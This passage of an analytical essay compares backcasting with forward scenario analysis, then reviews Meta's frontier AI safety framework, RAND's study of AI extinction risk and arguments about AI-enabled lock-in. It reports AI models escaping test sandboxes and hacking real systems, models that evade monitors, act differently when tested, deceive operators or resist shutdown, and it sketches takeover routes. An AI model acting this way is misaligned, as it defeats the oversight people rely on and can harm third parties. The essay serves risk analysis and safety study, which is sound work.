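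Tetlock and Richard Lebow found that imagining scenarios in detail can also reduce hindsight bias. When experts imagined in detail how the Cuban missile crisis could have ended in violence, they judged that a violent end had remained possible for longer. Scenarios can therefore correct the belief that events were inevitable, but experts have no way of knowing when to stop.

### Errors in each direction

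These experiments suggest that the two methods have different weaknesses, though almost none asked people to write a full backcast or forward scenario.

| Error | Reasoning backwards from a feared outcome | Reasoning forwards from the present |
|---|---|---|
| An imagined outcome seems likelier | Affects every backcast, since the outcome is fixed | Affects only the outcomes that the scenarios reach |
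| One explanation crowds out the rest | A particular danger, because the known ending makes a single story feel sufficient | Less severe while the ending stays open |
| People assume that things will go to plan | Reduced, since the plan has already failed | A particular danger, especially for people planning their own work |
| A detailed story seems likelier than a simple one | Applies to each pathway | Applies to each scenario |
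| The probabilities add up to more than one | Applies when analysts judge many pathways separately | Applies when analysts judge many scenarios separately |
| Causes that nobody listed get too little weight | Applies | Applies |

The two errors that are worse for backcasting tend to exaggerate either the outcome or a favourite route to it, while the error that is worse for forward reasoning tends to hide bad outcomes. That is a good reason to use backcasting to search for dangers, but not a good reason to trust its estimates of how likely they are.

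### Finding causes without judging probabilities

A defender of backcasting can reply that analysts could use it only to find the pathways, then assign probabilities by some other method.

An experiment published by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues in 1977 shows why this is difficult for one person to do. Participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why an event such as suicide or a campaign for political office might have occurred later in the patient's life. Some knew from the start that the event was hypothetical and that nobody had any information about whether it had happened, but they still rated it as more likely after explaining it. A backcaster likewise explains a catastrophe while knowing that it is imaginary.

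Having a second person estimate the probability of each step solves part of the problem, because that person has not spent a week imagining the collapse of a bank. But if they read the finished pathways, they will imagine the collapse too, helped by the vivid detail the first person added. Even a bare list of causes raises people's estimates. Tversky and Koehler reported in 1994 that people attributed an average of 58% of deaths in the United States to natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

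The true figure was 92%, so in that case the more detailed question brought people closer to the truth. In Tetlock's exercises, detail pushed the total above what is logically possible. Breaking an outcome into its causes tends to raise the estimate, which helps only if the estimate was too low to begin with. Analysts can check estimates about deaths against records, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they cannot tell from the higher figure alone whether they have corrected an error or added one.

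The reply therefore holds only if the separation is strict. The estimators should write down a probability for the end state before they see any pathway, so that they can later check how much the pathways changed their estimate and whether the change is justified. They should receive each pathway as a short list of conditions, and they should also estimate the probability that the outcome does not happen. Asking for frequencies may also help. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about 65% of people committed the conjunction fallacy when they estimated percentages, but only about 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 people fitted each description. An estimator could similarly consider 1,000 possible histories of a town and estimate in how many of them the works stop for four days.

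None of this undermines the search for causes. If a backcast reveals that a generator has fuel for only twelve hours, anyone can check the tank, and the discovery is equally useful whether the person who made it thinks the chance of a disaster is 1% or 30%. But a town that can afford to fix only some of the weaknesses it has found has to estimate probabilities.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared a full backcast with forward scenario building on the same risk problem. The torpedo study is the closest, but its brainstorming teams did not build scenarios forwards from the present, and its premortem teams did not trace steps in reverse order. Wiese and colleagues varied the order of the steps, but for ordinary tasks that people wanted to finish. Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, studied how temporal perspective affects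 creativity in planning an organisation's strategy.

A good experiment would vary the direction of reasoning and certainty about the outcome separately, as Mitchell and colleagues separated certainty from time. Some teams would know that a disaster happens and others would not. Within each group, half the teams would reason backward from the end of the period and half forward from the beginning. The cases could be several little-known accidents whose causes investigators have established, mixed with a few similar projects that went well. The researchers could then count the real causes each team found and its false alarms, and measure how well its probabilities distinguished the accidents from the successes.

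The 1989 experiments hint that treating the outcome as certain matters but the direction of reasoning does not. If so, people could get most of the benefit of backcasting by writing an ordinary forward scenario with a fixed ending. They could also see, while writing, whether each step made the next one likely.

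## Meta's framework for catastrophic AI outcomes

AI developers can check some steps of an imagined disaster by experiment. If a cyberattack would require an AI model that can break into a company's network, developers can give their model a practice network and see how far it gets. Meta bases its safety rules for advanced models on such tests and calls this an "outcomes-led approach" in the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026.

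Meta first names a catastrophic outcome to prevent. It then derives threat scenarios, which are pathways that may be sufficient to cause the outcome. It lists the capabilities and tendencies a model would need for each scenario and tests its models for them. If releasing a model could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, meaning that the model would be a material factor, Meta rates it as high risk and will release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

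### A cyberattack, from outcome to test

One of Meta's cybersecurity outcomes is that AI makes it substantially easier or cheaper to carry out an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the matching scenario, AI helps an attacker break into an organisation with typical security, using much less money or time than they would need without advanced AI. The attacker might demand a ransom or steal the organisation's most valuable secrets.

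Working back from this outcome, Meta gives four examples of capabilities that would help cause it: running a whole intrusion without setting off alarms, writing personalised phishing messages in bulk, creating malware that evades detection, and mapping a complex network faster than a human expert. The outcome is much vaguer than the ECB's 300 basis points, because Meta doesn't say how many deaths or how large a financial loss would count.

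Testing starts with simple exercises, many of them "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and has it attack realistic networks of several machines. Completing even one of these attacks without triggering an alarm could confirm the high rating.

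Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) describes how the company applied its framework to Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. With ten attempts at each cybersecurity puzzle, Muse Spark solved 79% of a public set and 86% of Meta's own, so it went on to the harder tests, some of which the security company Irregular ran. The model solved 19 of 27 isolated tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but completed none of ten full attacks. It could scout a network and sometimes break into the first machine, but it consistently failed to move on to other machines. Meta rated the cyber risk as moderate.

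In a fault tree, the steps of this attack would sit under an AND gate because every step must succeed, so a model working alone fails if it lacks one of the skills. As Meta acknowledges, that gap may not stop a human attacker who has the missing skill and uses the model for the rest. Muse Spark's failure in all ten attacks therefore shows that it could not carry out the scenario by itself, but does not rule out that it could be a material factor. Comparing human attackers with and without the model would test this more directly.

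Muse Spark's skill at isolated tasks is also hard to judge. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved four of the six isolated tasks that Irregular classed as hard or expert-level. Meta's breakdown shows it solving only one of 12 hard challenges, which include full attacks, so the two companies presumably graded difficulty differently.

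The next version of the model did much better on the puzzles, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

| Measure | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public set of puzzles, one attempt each | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Meta's own set of puzzles, one attempt each | 72.0% | 89.9% |
| Full attacks on networks, one attempt each | 0% | 0.5% |
| Cyber risk before safeguards | Moderate | High risk not ruled out |

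A success rate of 0.5% means one success in 200 attempts. Meta released the model after adding safeguards that it judged sufficient to bring the risk back to moderate or lower.

### Do outcomes last longer than capabilities?

Meta starts from outcomes because it considers them "more stable and enduring" than the capabilities of any particular model. The table supports this, since the score on the public puzzles rose by more than 27 percentage points in under three months while the outcome Meta wanted to prevent stayed the same. A company that defined danger by puzzle scores would have to keep revising its definition.

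However, Meta has changed its own outcomes. In the first version of the framework, Meta (2025) described the corresponding outcome as the automated end-to-end compromise of a large corporate network protected by best practices. This describes something an AI might do rather than a harm to people. Fourteen months later, Meta replaced it with wording that mentions casualties and financial loss. Its argument for stability is therefore sound only if the outcome is a real end state rather than a capability labelled as an outcome.

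Meta also changed its response to dangerous models, relabeling its two higher risk levels from "Stop development" and "Do not release" to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the first version already allowed development to resume once Meta had found adequate safeguards.

### Four criteria and the harms they exclude

Meta includes an outcome in the framework only if it meets all four of these criteria:

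| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Meta can identify a causal pathway to the outcome, with at least one scenario along it that Meta can simulate |
| Catastrophic | The harm would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible |
| Net new | Nobody could currently cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those skills without general-purpose AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the catastrophic effects immediately, or would have no feasible way to prevent them once the outcome occurred |

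"Plausible" is misleading here, since the criterion concerns what Meta can simulate, not how likely the outcome is. A likely disaster would not meet it if nobody could turn part of that disaster into a test. This makes sense for a company deciding what to test, but an outcome's absence from the list is not evidence that it is unlikely.

The third criterion has improved. In 2025, Meta compared each outcome with what people could do using "existing tools and resources", which could include other companies' AI models. The comparison now excludes general-purpose AI, so Meta does not remove an outcome from the list just because a competitor's model already makes it possible.

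The argument for the fourth criterion is that people have time to respond to a slow, repairable harm after a model's release, but may not have time to respond to an immediate or permanent one. Meta says that gradual or partly repairable harms are still serious, but it leaves them to other safety processes and does not list them. One example might be AI-generated falsehoods that weaken trust in elections over ten years. But a slow harm may become irreparable even if it looked repairable at every earlier check.

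Because of the "or" in this criterion, a slow harm can still qualify if it is permanent. Lock-in might take decades to develop, but it would be hard to undo. Lock-in is more likely to fail the first criterion, since Meta would struggle to simulate decades of politics before releasing a model. The same goes for gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI systems without a sudden takeover.

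Meta does not seem to apply the fourth criterion strictly either. Another of its cybersecurity outcomes is fraud on a huge scale, including scams in which criminals slowly build a victim's trust. Such losses accumulate gradually, and banks can sometimes recover part of the money. Meta does not explain why this outcome qualifies.

### Starting from a failure of oversight

In version 2, Meta added loss of control, which it defines as people no longer being able to direct, modify, contain or shut down powerful AI systems, and having no feasible way to regain that ability. For this outcome, Meta starts from two failures of oversight, in which a developer loses the ability to judge a model's safety before release or to monitor the model in use. It does not start from the final harms because it thinks many of them may be impossible to foresee. Meta chose this approach after it found in its threat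 modelling that many pathways to loss of control involve the failure of one or more of the same few controls.

Meta works back from each failure as it does for cyberattacks. Safety testing could fail because new capabilities appear faster than staff can evaluate them, or because a model behaves differently in tests than in use. Monitoring could fail because a model disables the monitors or learns to evade them. One of the matching tests measures whether a model can pursue a hidden task without doing its assigned task noticeably worse. Muse Spark struggled to do this.

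Meta backcasts only from the failed control to the present. It assumes the rest of the pathway, reasoning that an AI system outside human control would not always perform as intended, so catastrophic harm would eventually follow. The ECB's test also stopped short of collapse, but supervisors can compare a bank's remaining capital with the amount it is required to hold. Meta has no comparable measure of how close a monitoring failure would come to catastrophe.

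Starting from a shared step is efficient if the pathways do share it. Meta has not published the pathways behind its finding, so outsiders cannot look for pathways that avoid the controls it chose. Even if every pathway breaks at least one of four controls, securing two of them leaves open any pathway that breaks only the other two. Meta names two more controls, people's capacity to oversee AI and their ability to contain it, but says it cannot yet assess them rigorously. People could gradually lose the capacity for oversight as they rely on AI and lose the skills to check it, so Meta is at least investigating one slow harm.

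Meta concedes that behavioural tests alone cannot establish that an evaluation is reliable, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole evaluation look credible. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model it had examined before. Meta found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities.

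The loss-of-control tests also include Agentic Misalignment, which measures harmful behaviour such as resisting shutdown. Muse Spark scored 47.7% (lower is better), against Meta's illustrative limit of 50%. Meta published the limit and the score in the same month, so outsiders cannot tell whether it set the limit before seeing the result. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1%, so the question matters less for that model.

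In August 2026, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about a containment failure the company had just disclosed. During a cybersecurity test, Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. Meta was the third major AI developer to report such an incident, after Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

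Four weeks before the disclosure, Meta had published a rating of moderate or lower for the model's loss-of-control risk. That rating concerned safety testing and monitoring, so the incident does not directly contradict it, but it does show how much the rating left out. Meta's examples of failed containment involved a model copying itself out through a security flaw or acquiring resources on its own. Here, a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. A backcaster who considers only a clever AI escaping could easily miss this pathway, which began with an ordinary mistake during a safety test.

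### What other companies do, and what version 2 fixes

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposed that AI developers borrow techniques from other dangerous industries. These included the fishbone method, which works back from a harm to its causes, and scenario analysis, which can work forward to possible consequences. Many companies have since published safety frameworks, but few of them trace harms in either direction.

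*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and the first version of Meta's framework got 21%. Meta scored highest on risk modelling, which examines how a risk turns into harm, with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. Only these two companies published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. OpenAI had inclusion criteria much like Meta's, while Amazon and Google DeepMind defined their thresholds by what a model can do.

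Meta's 41% is still a low score. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to break each pathway into discrete, measurable steps, using methods such as fault trees. They credited only xAI with publishing such a risk model, which described step by step how someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon. Meta had published scenarios but withheld the full details of their steps. xAI also quantified the outcome it wanted to prevent as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

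These scores measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do. AI Lab Watch, which rated a broader range of safety practices, gave Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes version 2 as "significantly updated and more rigorous." This is partly true when measured against the weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found.

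| Weakness in the earlier version | Version 2 |
|---|---|
| No mention of loss of control | Covers it, with two outcomes and four scenarios |
| Pathways not broken into published steps | Adds more example capabilities and some numerical test thresholds, but still withholds the full steps |
| No published probability or severity for each scenario | Still none |
| Little involvement of outside experts | Promises to report what access outside evaluators had, but consults experts only "where appropriate" |

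Meta says it is still working out how to balance transparency and security. Security is a good reason not to publish every step towards a biological weapon or a cyberattack. But Meta could show the full pathways to independent reviewers and let them publish a judgment on whether any steps or routes are missing. The reviewers could also check Meta's claim that many pathways to loss of control pass through the same few controls.

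## RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction

Meta leaves an outcome off its list if it cannot simulate part of a pathway to that outcome. Nobody can test human extinction, so researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its cold-war work on nuclear strategy, tried to reason out what it would take for AI to cause it. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025.

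Vermeer describes their approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They set out to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". One good scenario would refute it. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not estimate a probability. Vermeer doubted that such estimates, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, were much use to policymakers.

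The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that only might work does not refute it. Engineers responsible for a reactor would usually reverse the burden of proof and treat the reactor as dangerous until someone showed it was safe. By that standard, the same inconclusive scenario would be a reason for concern.

### Warheads, pathogens and greenhouse gases

The team chose nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change because many people already regard them as existential risks.

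RAND's researchers considered three ways AI could be involved in nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control of the systems. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the RAND report concluded that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing a launch "at present". A stronger reason to doubt extinction is that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, Vermeer writes. There are too few warheads to target everyone or to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. An AI that got past the safeguards could therefore cause an enormous catastrophe, but probably not extinction.

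The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought engineered pathogens could probably be lethal enough, but the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. They could not rule out extinction by this route or determine whether it was likely.

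The third route is malicious geoengineering, or heating the planet on purpose. Industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move to the poles if necessary. The quantity of the more powerful gases needed is less than the mass of plastic that people produce in a year, but that is still a large amount to make in secret.

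The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's researchers calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. They had found a physically sufficient way to end humanity, but no strong reason to think it would require an AI.

### Why survivors matter so much

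A strict end state works like an AND gate with an input for every community on Earth. Suppose people live in 1,000 isolated communities, and a disaster has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys them all is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000

This disaster would be expected to kill 99% of humanity, yet it would almost never cause extinction. That calculation no longer holds if a single cause reaches every community at once, as a storm reached both the power line and the generator in the waterworks example. Explosions are local and people can isolate themselves from an infection, but everyone shares one atmosphere. This is why the team took geoengineering more seriously than nuclear war, although nuclear war is a much more familiar danger.

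The strict definition also excludes many terrible outcomes. A nuclear war that killed seven billion people would not meet it, nor would a permanent dictatorship. An earlier assessment by RAND (2024), written to help the US government's emergency planners, covered catastrophic as well as existential risks. It included nuclear war, along with AI, asteroid and comet impacts, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

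People who seem to disagree about extinction may have different end states in mind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and includes the collapse of civilisation for others. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (October 2026) reported on a Lancet study that appears to contradict RAND about nuclear war, but the article's summary describes the harm as "an apocalypse", which need not kill everyone. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects human extinction as a definition of existential catastrophe.

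Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the first one. Their conclusion about nuclear war therefore depends partly on how many years after the war they consider. An end state of "no humans alive within ten years" would exclude more pathways than "no humans alive within a thousand years", so an analyst should specify the time frame.

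Two of the authors have since worked on outcomes short of extinction. Vermeer co-wrote an exercise for RAND in which participants advised the US president about uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computer networks. Moon helped to model how people could gradually lose their ability to make their own decisions, according to RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026).

### Four required capabilities

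The team worked back from extinction along each route and identified four things an AI would need. Vermeer writes that an AI would fail without all four.

| Requirement | Why extinction requires it | Would a disaster with survivors require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Someone must overcome major obstacles and pursue the last survivors | No, billions could die in a war that nobody meant to go so far |
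| Control of key physical systems | The AI needs a way to do physical harm | Not if it can persuade people to do the harm |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people | It needs their help, and they would stop it if they knew its aim | Not always, since some people would attack their enemies willingly |
| The ability to run without human maintainers | Power and data centres would fail before the AI had finished | No |

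The first and last requirements follow largely from choosing an end state as strict as extinction. Someone who watched only for an AI that met all four would get no warning of a catastrophe that killed half of humanity.

RAND also treats the four as indicators of extinction risk, but they are not equally useful. Companies want AI that can persuade customers and run factories, so those two abilities will appear in many futures that end well. An objective of causing extinction would be much more alarming, but an AI that could deceive people would presumably hide it. The ability to run without people is probably the best indicator, because it would be rare and hard to conceal. It would require power stations, chip factories and repair robots that no longer needed staff.

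Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI-safety research. The first three would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person, which is useful because nobody knows which to expect. The team had found nuclear arsenals insufficient to cause extinction, but it also considered attackers who combine methods, and nuclear weapons could kill people who had survived another disaster. RAND has since produced an index of the risks from AI tools that could help someone make biological weapons.

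Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits. This claim is too strong, because someone who cares a great deal about the benefits might still accept a delay if the risk were high enough. A delay would postpone the benefits, not necessarily forfeit them. Deciding whether a delay is worthwhile requires some estimate of the risk, which the study deliberately did not make.

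### Routes the team did not examine

Vermeer explains the hypothesis by saying that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out with "any tools hypothetically at its disposal". The team examined three sets of tools. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these. This is the problem of omitted branches again, and it is worse here because the AI might be better than the analysts at thinking of new branches.

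The Observatory's more specific objection is that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. The Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI might likewise need to kill only a tiny fraction of humanity before the rest surrendered, and it could then take as long as it liked to kill them. The comparison understates what a takeover would require, because it counts the victims of one bombing and leaves out the army that had already invaded. Still, the study's calculations do not cover this pathway. An AI already in charge would not need to hide from the authorities, and isolation would protect communities less if the AI had centuries to find them.

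A commenter on the article replied that this judged the study by a different standard, since RAND had deliberately limited it to techniques that could kill everyone. That is a fair defence of the study, but not of a general conclusion that AI would find it very hard to cause extinction. RAND does not appear to have published a reply.

The claim that extinction would have to be intentional is also open to question. In a well-known thought experiment, which ABC News mentions, an AI turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories, and people die as a side effect of its taking the land and materials. Intent looks essential in RAND's three routes because they all require someone to pursue survivors or hide a huge chemical operation. An AI that used up everything people need to live would not have to intend their extinction. It would still have to control physical systems and run without people,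 so those two requirements are harder to dispute than intent.

### What a failed search can show

The team's failure to find a conclusive scenario is some evidence that none exists. How much depends on how likely they were to find one if it did. Let *h* be the probability, before the search, that a route exists, and *f* the probability that the search would find it. If the team never mistakes an unworkable route for a real one, then after an unsuccessful search:

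P(a route exists) = h(1 − f) ÷ (1 − hf)

Suppose *h* is 50%. If the team had a 90% chance of finding a route if one exists, failing to find one reduces the probability to about 9%. If they had only a 10% chance, it reduces the probability only to about 47%.

*f* may be fairly high for known physical hazards, since scientists understand explosions and greenhouse gases well. It must be much lower for technology that nobody has invented. A physicist in 1900 who listed every way to destroy a city with one bomb would have left out nuclear fission, which scientists discovered only in 1938. RAND could roughly estimate *f* by asking separate teams to search without seeing each other's lists. If each team found several routes that the others had missed, there would probably be more to find. Close agreement would be less informative, because the teams might all have read the same books.

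Critics of the Observatory's article asked for a concrete counterexample, and the article did not supply a detailed one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, has admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". This does not necessarily defeat the argument, since a beginner can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. But even a grandmaster cannot checkmate anyone with a lone king, so the argument works only if there is a way to win. RAND asked whether it is physically possible to cause human extinction, and the geoengineering result suggests that it is. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether an AI could do it while people were trying to stop it.

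### Assumptions that 2026 has overtaken

In 2025, it was still reasonable to treat an AI breaking into protected computer systems by itself as a future possibility. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a widely used online library of AI models (Klare, 2026, *How AI Could Kill Us All*). After that incident, nobody should rely on AI lacking the skill to attempt a break-in to a nuclear command system. The incident does not show that an AI could launch missiles, because such a system is much harder to reach than a software library.

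Klare also takes the incident as a sign that AI will pursue its own interests. The evidence for that is weaker, because OpenAI had set the models to carry out cyberattacks. The models ignored the limits of the task, which is dangerous, but this falls far short of RAND's first requirement, an objective of causing extinction.

Deception is also no longer hypothetical. Vermeer noted in 2025 that developers had seen AI scheme and deceive, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists deceiving human operators among the warning signs that people have already observed. The RAND report said AI could transform the design of pathogens, and by September 2026 Klare could quote a headline about an AI that had created viruses not found in nature. This part of the report now describes the present, although a new virus is not necessarily dangerous and design is only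 one of the steps an attacker would need.

The report's assumptions about robots are becoming outdated more slowly. RAND assumed that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to spread a pathogen. The Observatory replied that an AI could hire people, though that is a form of the human help RAND had in mind. RAND warns in a separate paper that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

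The ability to run without people is the requirement that has changed least in 2026. AI systems now write much of their developers' software, but they still depend on human workers to keep power stations, chip factories and data centres going, so an AI that killed those workers today would soon stop running.

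## Pathways to lock-in derived from the conditions for permanence

A permanent dictatorship, the usual example of lock-in, could shape the future for as long as human extinction would. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses the term "value lock-in" for an event that makes one set of values, or several sets together, last for an enormous length of time. He compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may later set in a beautiful or deformed shape. A review, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), calls three assumptions behind this picture contentious: that society is still easy to shape, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity". The third assumption needs an argument most, because history so far is full of change.

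### Long-lasting and irreversible

MacAskill has since found "lock-in" an awkward term, because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. A dictator who could give up power at any time but never wants to is not trapped, yet MacAskill considers such cases central. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, therefore uses the term "persistent path dependence" instead. An effect shows persistent path dependence if it could easily have turned out otherwise, will probably last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably makes the future better or worse.

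Something can last a long time without being irreversible. The pyramids of Giza have kept their shape for about 4,500 years, but a government with enough explosives could change it in a week. A society can also pass a point of no return and keep changing. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times afterwards, but a future led by the other country would no longer be possible.

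*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, handles both cases by defining lock-in as a drop in uncertainty. Suppose five ideologies each have a 20% chance of prevailing in the long run, and after some event one of them has a 95% chance. The event has locked in the outcome, even if that ideology takes another century to prevail. A backcaster therefore has to look for both the date when the end state begins and the earlier date when it becomes very hard to avoid. An intervention between those dates is probably too late.

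### Why history gives the wrong forecast

Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, and even much smaller cases of lock-in are disputed. The standard example of technological lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survives despite better layouts. But Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan (2009) tested how often people stay with an inferior product in laboratory markets and found no examples.

A long period of change can end, even if history suggests that no order lasts. MacAskill compares this to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. The analogy doesn't show whether the current period of change will end. To judge that, an analyst can start from a society that has stopped changing and ask what must have caused that. Doing this in advance matters because people living under a permanent order may have no chance to correct it, whereas engineers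 can investigate an accident and improve the next reactor.

### Removing the causes of change one by one

*AGI and Lock-In* can be read as a backward argument of this kind. Past rulers lost control because they died, later generations held different values, their subjects or officials rebelled, or outsiders attacked. A permanent order would need to avoid all these causes, so the paper examines whether AGI could remove them. It concludes that AGI could keep many features of society stable for up to trillions of years.

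Holden Karnofsky makes the same argument more informally in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021). Many emperors would have liked to keep things as they were forever, and he asks what prevented them.

| What has ended past regimes | How advanced AI might remove it | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die | They live on, in their bodies or as software copies, or an AI enforces their wishes | A ruler who lives for centuries may have a change of heart |
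| New generations have new values | Rulers design the next generation of AI systems, and perhaps of people, to agree with them | Values may have unforeseen results in a new situation |
| Subjects or officials rebel | AI watches everyone, and AI police and soldiers obey | People may resist while the rulers are still building this system |
| Rival states attack | One state dominates, or defence becomes much easier than attack | Karnofsky considers this the hardest cause to remove |
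| Disasters and inventions upset plans | Better forecasting, and eventually little left to invent | Nobody knows whether invention runs out |

Removing most of the causes of change is not enough to make a regime permanent. Suppose a regime faces four independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of ending it in any year. Its chance of lasting 300 years is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. Eliminating three of the dangers raises this only to about 5%. For an even chance of lasting 300 years, the total risk has to fall to about 0.23% a year. Permanence therefore sits above an AND gate, meaning that it requires every major source of change to be suppressed. This is encouraging for anyone trying to prevent it, since one surviving source may be enough.

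AGI could threaten all the sources at once. MacAskill summarizes the argument by imagining a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution. The power trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, gives the AGI control of military and police machines, and stores copies of it in many places. As the working AGI learns and changes, the power reloads an original copy to check that the goal has not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

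The copies matter because they allow errors to be corrected. Suppose there are five copies, each with a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and engineers restore any copy that disagrees with the majority. The majority is corrupted only if at least three copies fail in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 100,000. With seven copies, the chance falls to about 1 in 3 million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. The system would not protect against a saboteur who altered every copy, or against a mistake in the original, which every copy would repeat.

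### What happens when dictators die

Political scientists have data on one of these causes, the death of a leader. The press release *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) describes a study of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime was still in place through the following year. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a leader died, compared with 32% when leaders left in other ways. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) conclude in *When Dictators Die* that most changes of leader create an opportunity for regime change but that death in office does not.

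This weakens the idea that mortality is what keeps regimes from lasting. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines how individual leaders lose power. Among leaders since the Cold War who had concentrated power in their own hands and ruled for at least 20 years, 40% died in office, 20% left because of protests and 13% through civil war. If immortality prevented those deaths and left the other risks unchanged, such leaders would rule for roughly two thirds longer, which is far from permanent.

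The figures also suggest that a ruling group may not need immortality to stay in power, so they are only partly reassuring. But surviving for a year after a leader's death does not show that a regime can last for centuries. The Soviet Union outlived Stalin and Brezhnev but ended after 69 years and eight leaders.

Choosing an heir is risky too. Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency of Kazakhstan to a chosen successor in 2019, after 29 years, but kept control of the security council. In January 2022, during mass protests, the successor forced him out of that post. An AI could remove this danger if it reliably shared the ruler's aims. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

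### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed MacAskill's book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) and doubted that immortality leads to either stable values or world domination. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age either, but people keep changing it and it "consistently rots". Nor does immortality have to lead to domination, since immortals could just as easily keep competing with one another.

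Error correction partly answers the point about software. Programs change mostly because their owners want new features or because the machines around them change, and a ruler who wanted to keep the old version could pay to maintain it. Interpretation is a harder problem, because a constitution written before some invention must eventually be applied to it, and the stored original may reach a conclusion that none of its makers expected. Reloading the original guarantees a consistent judge, but its rulings could still change society.

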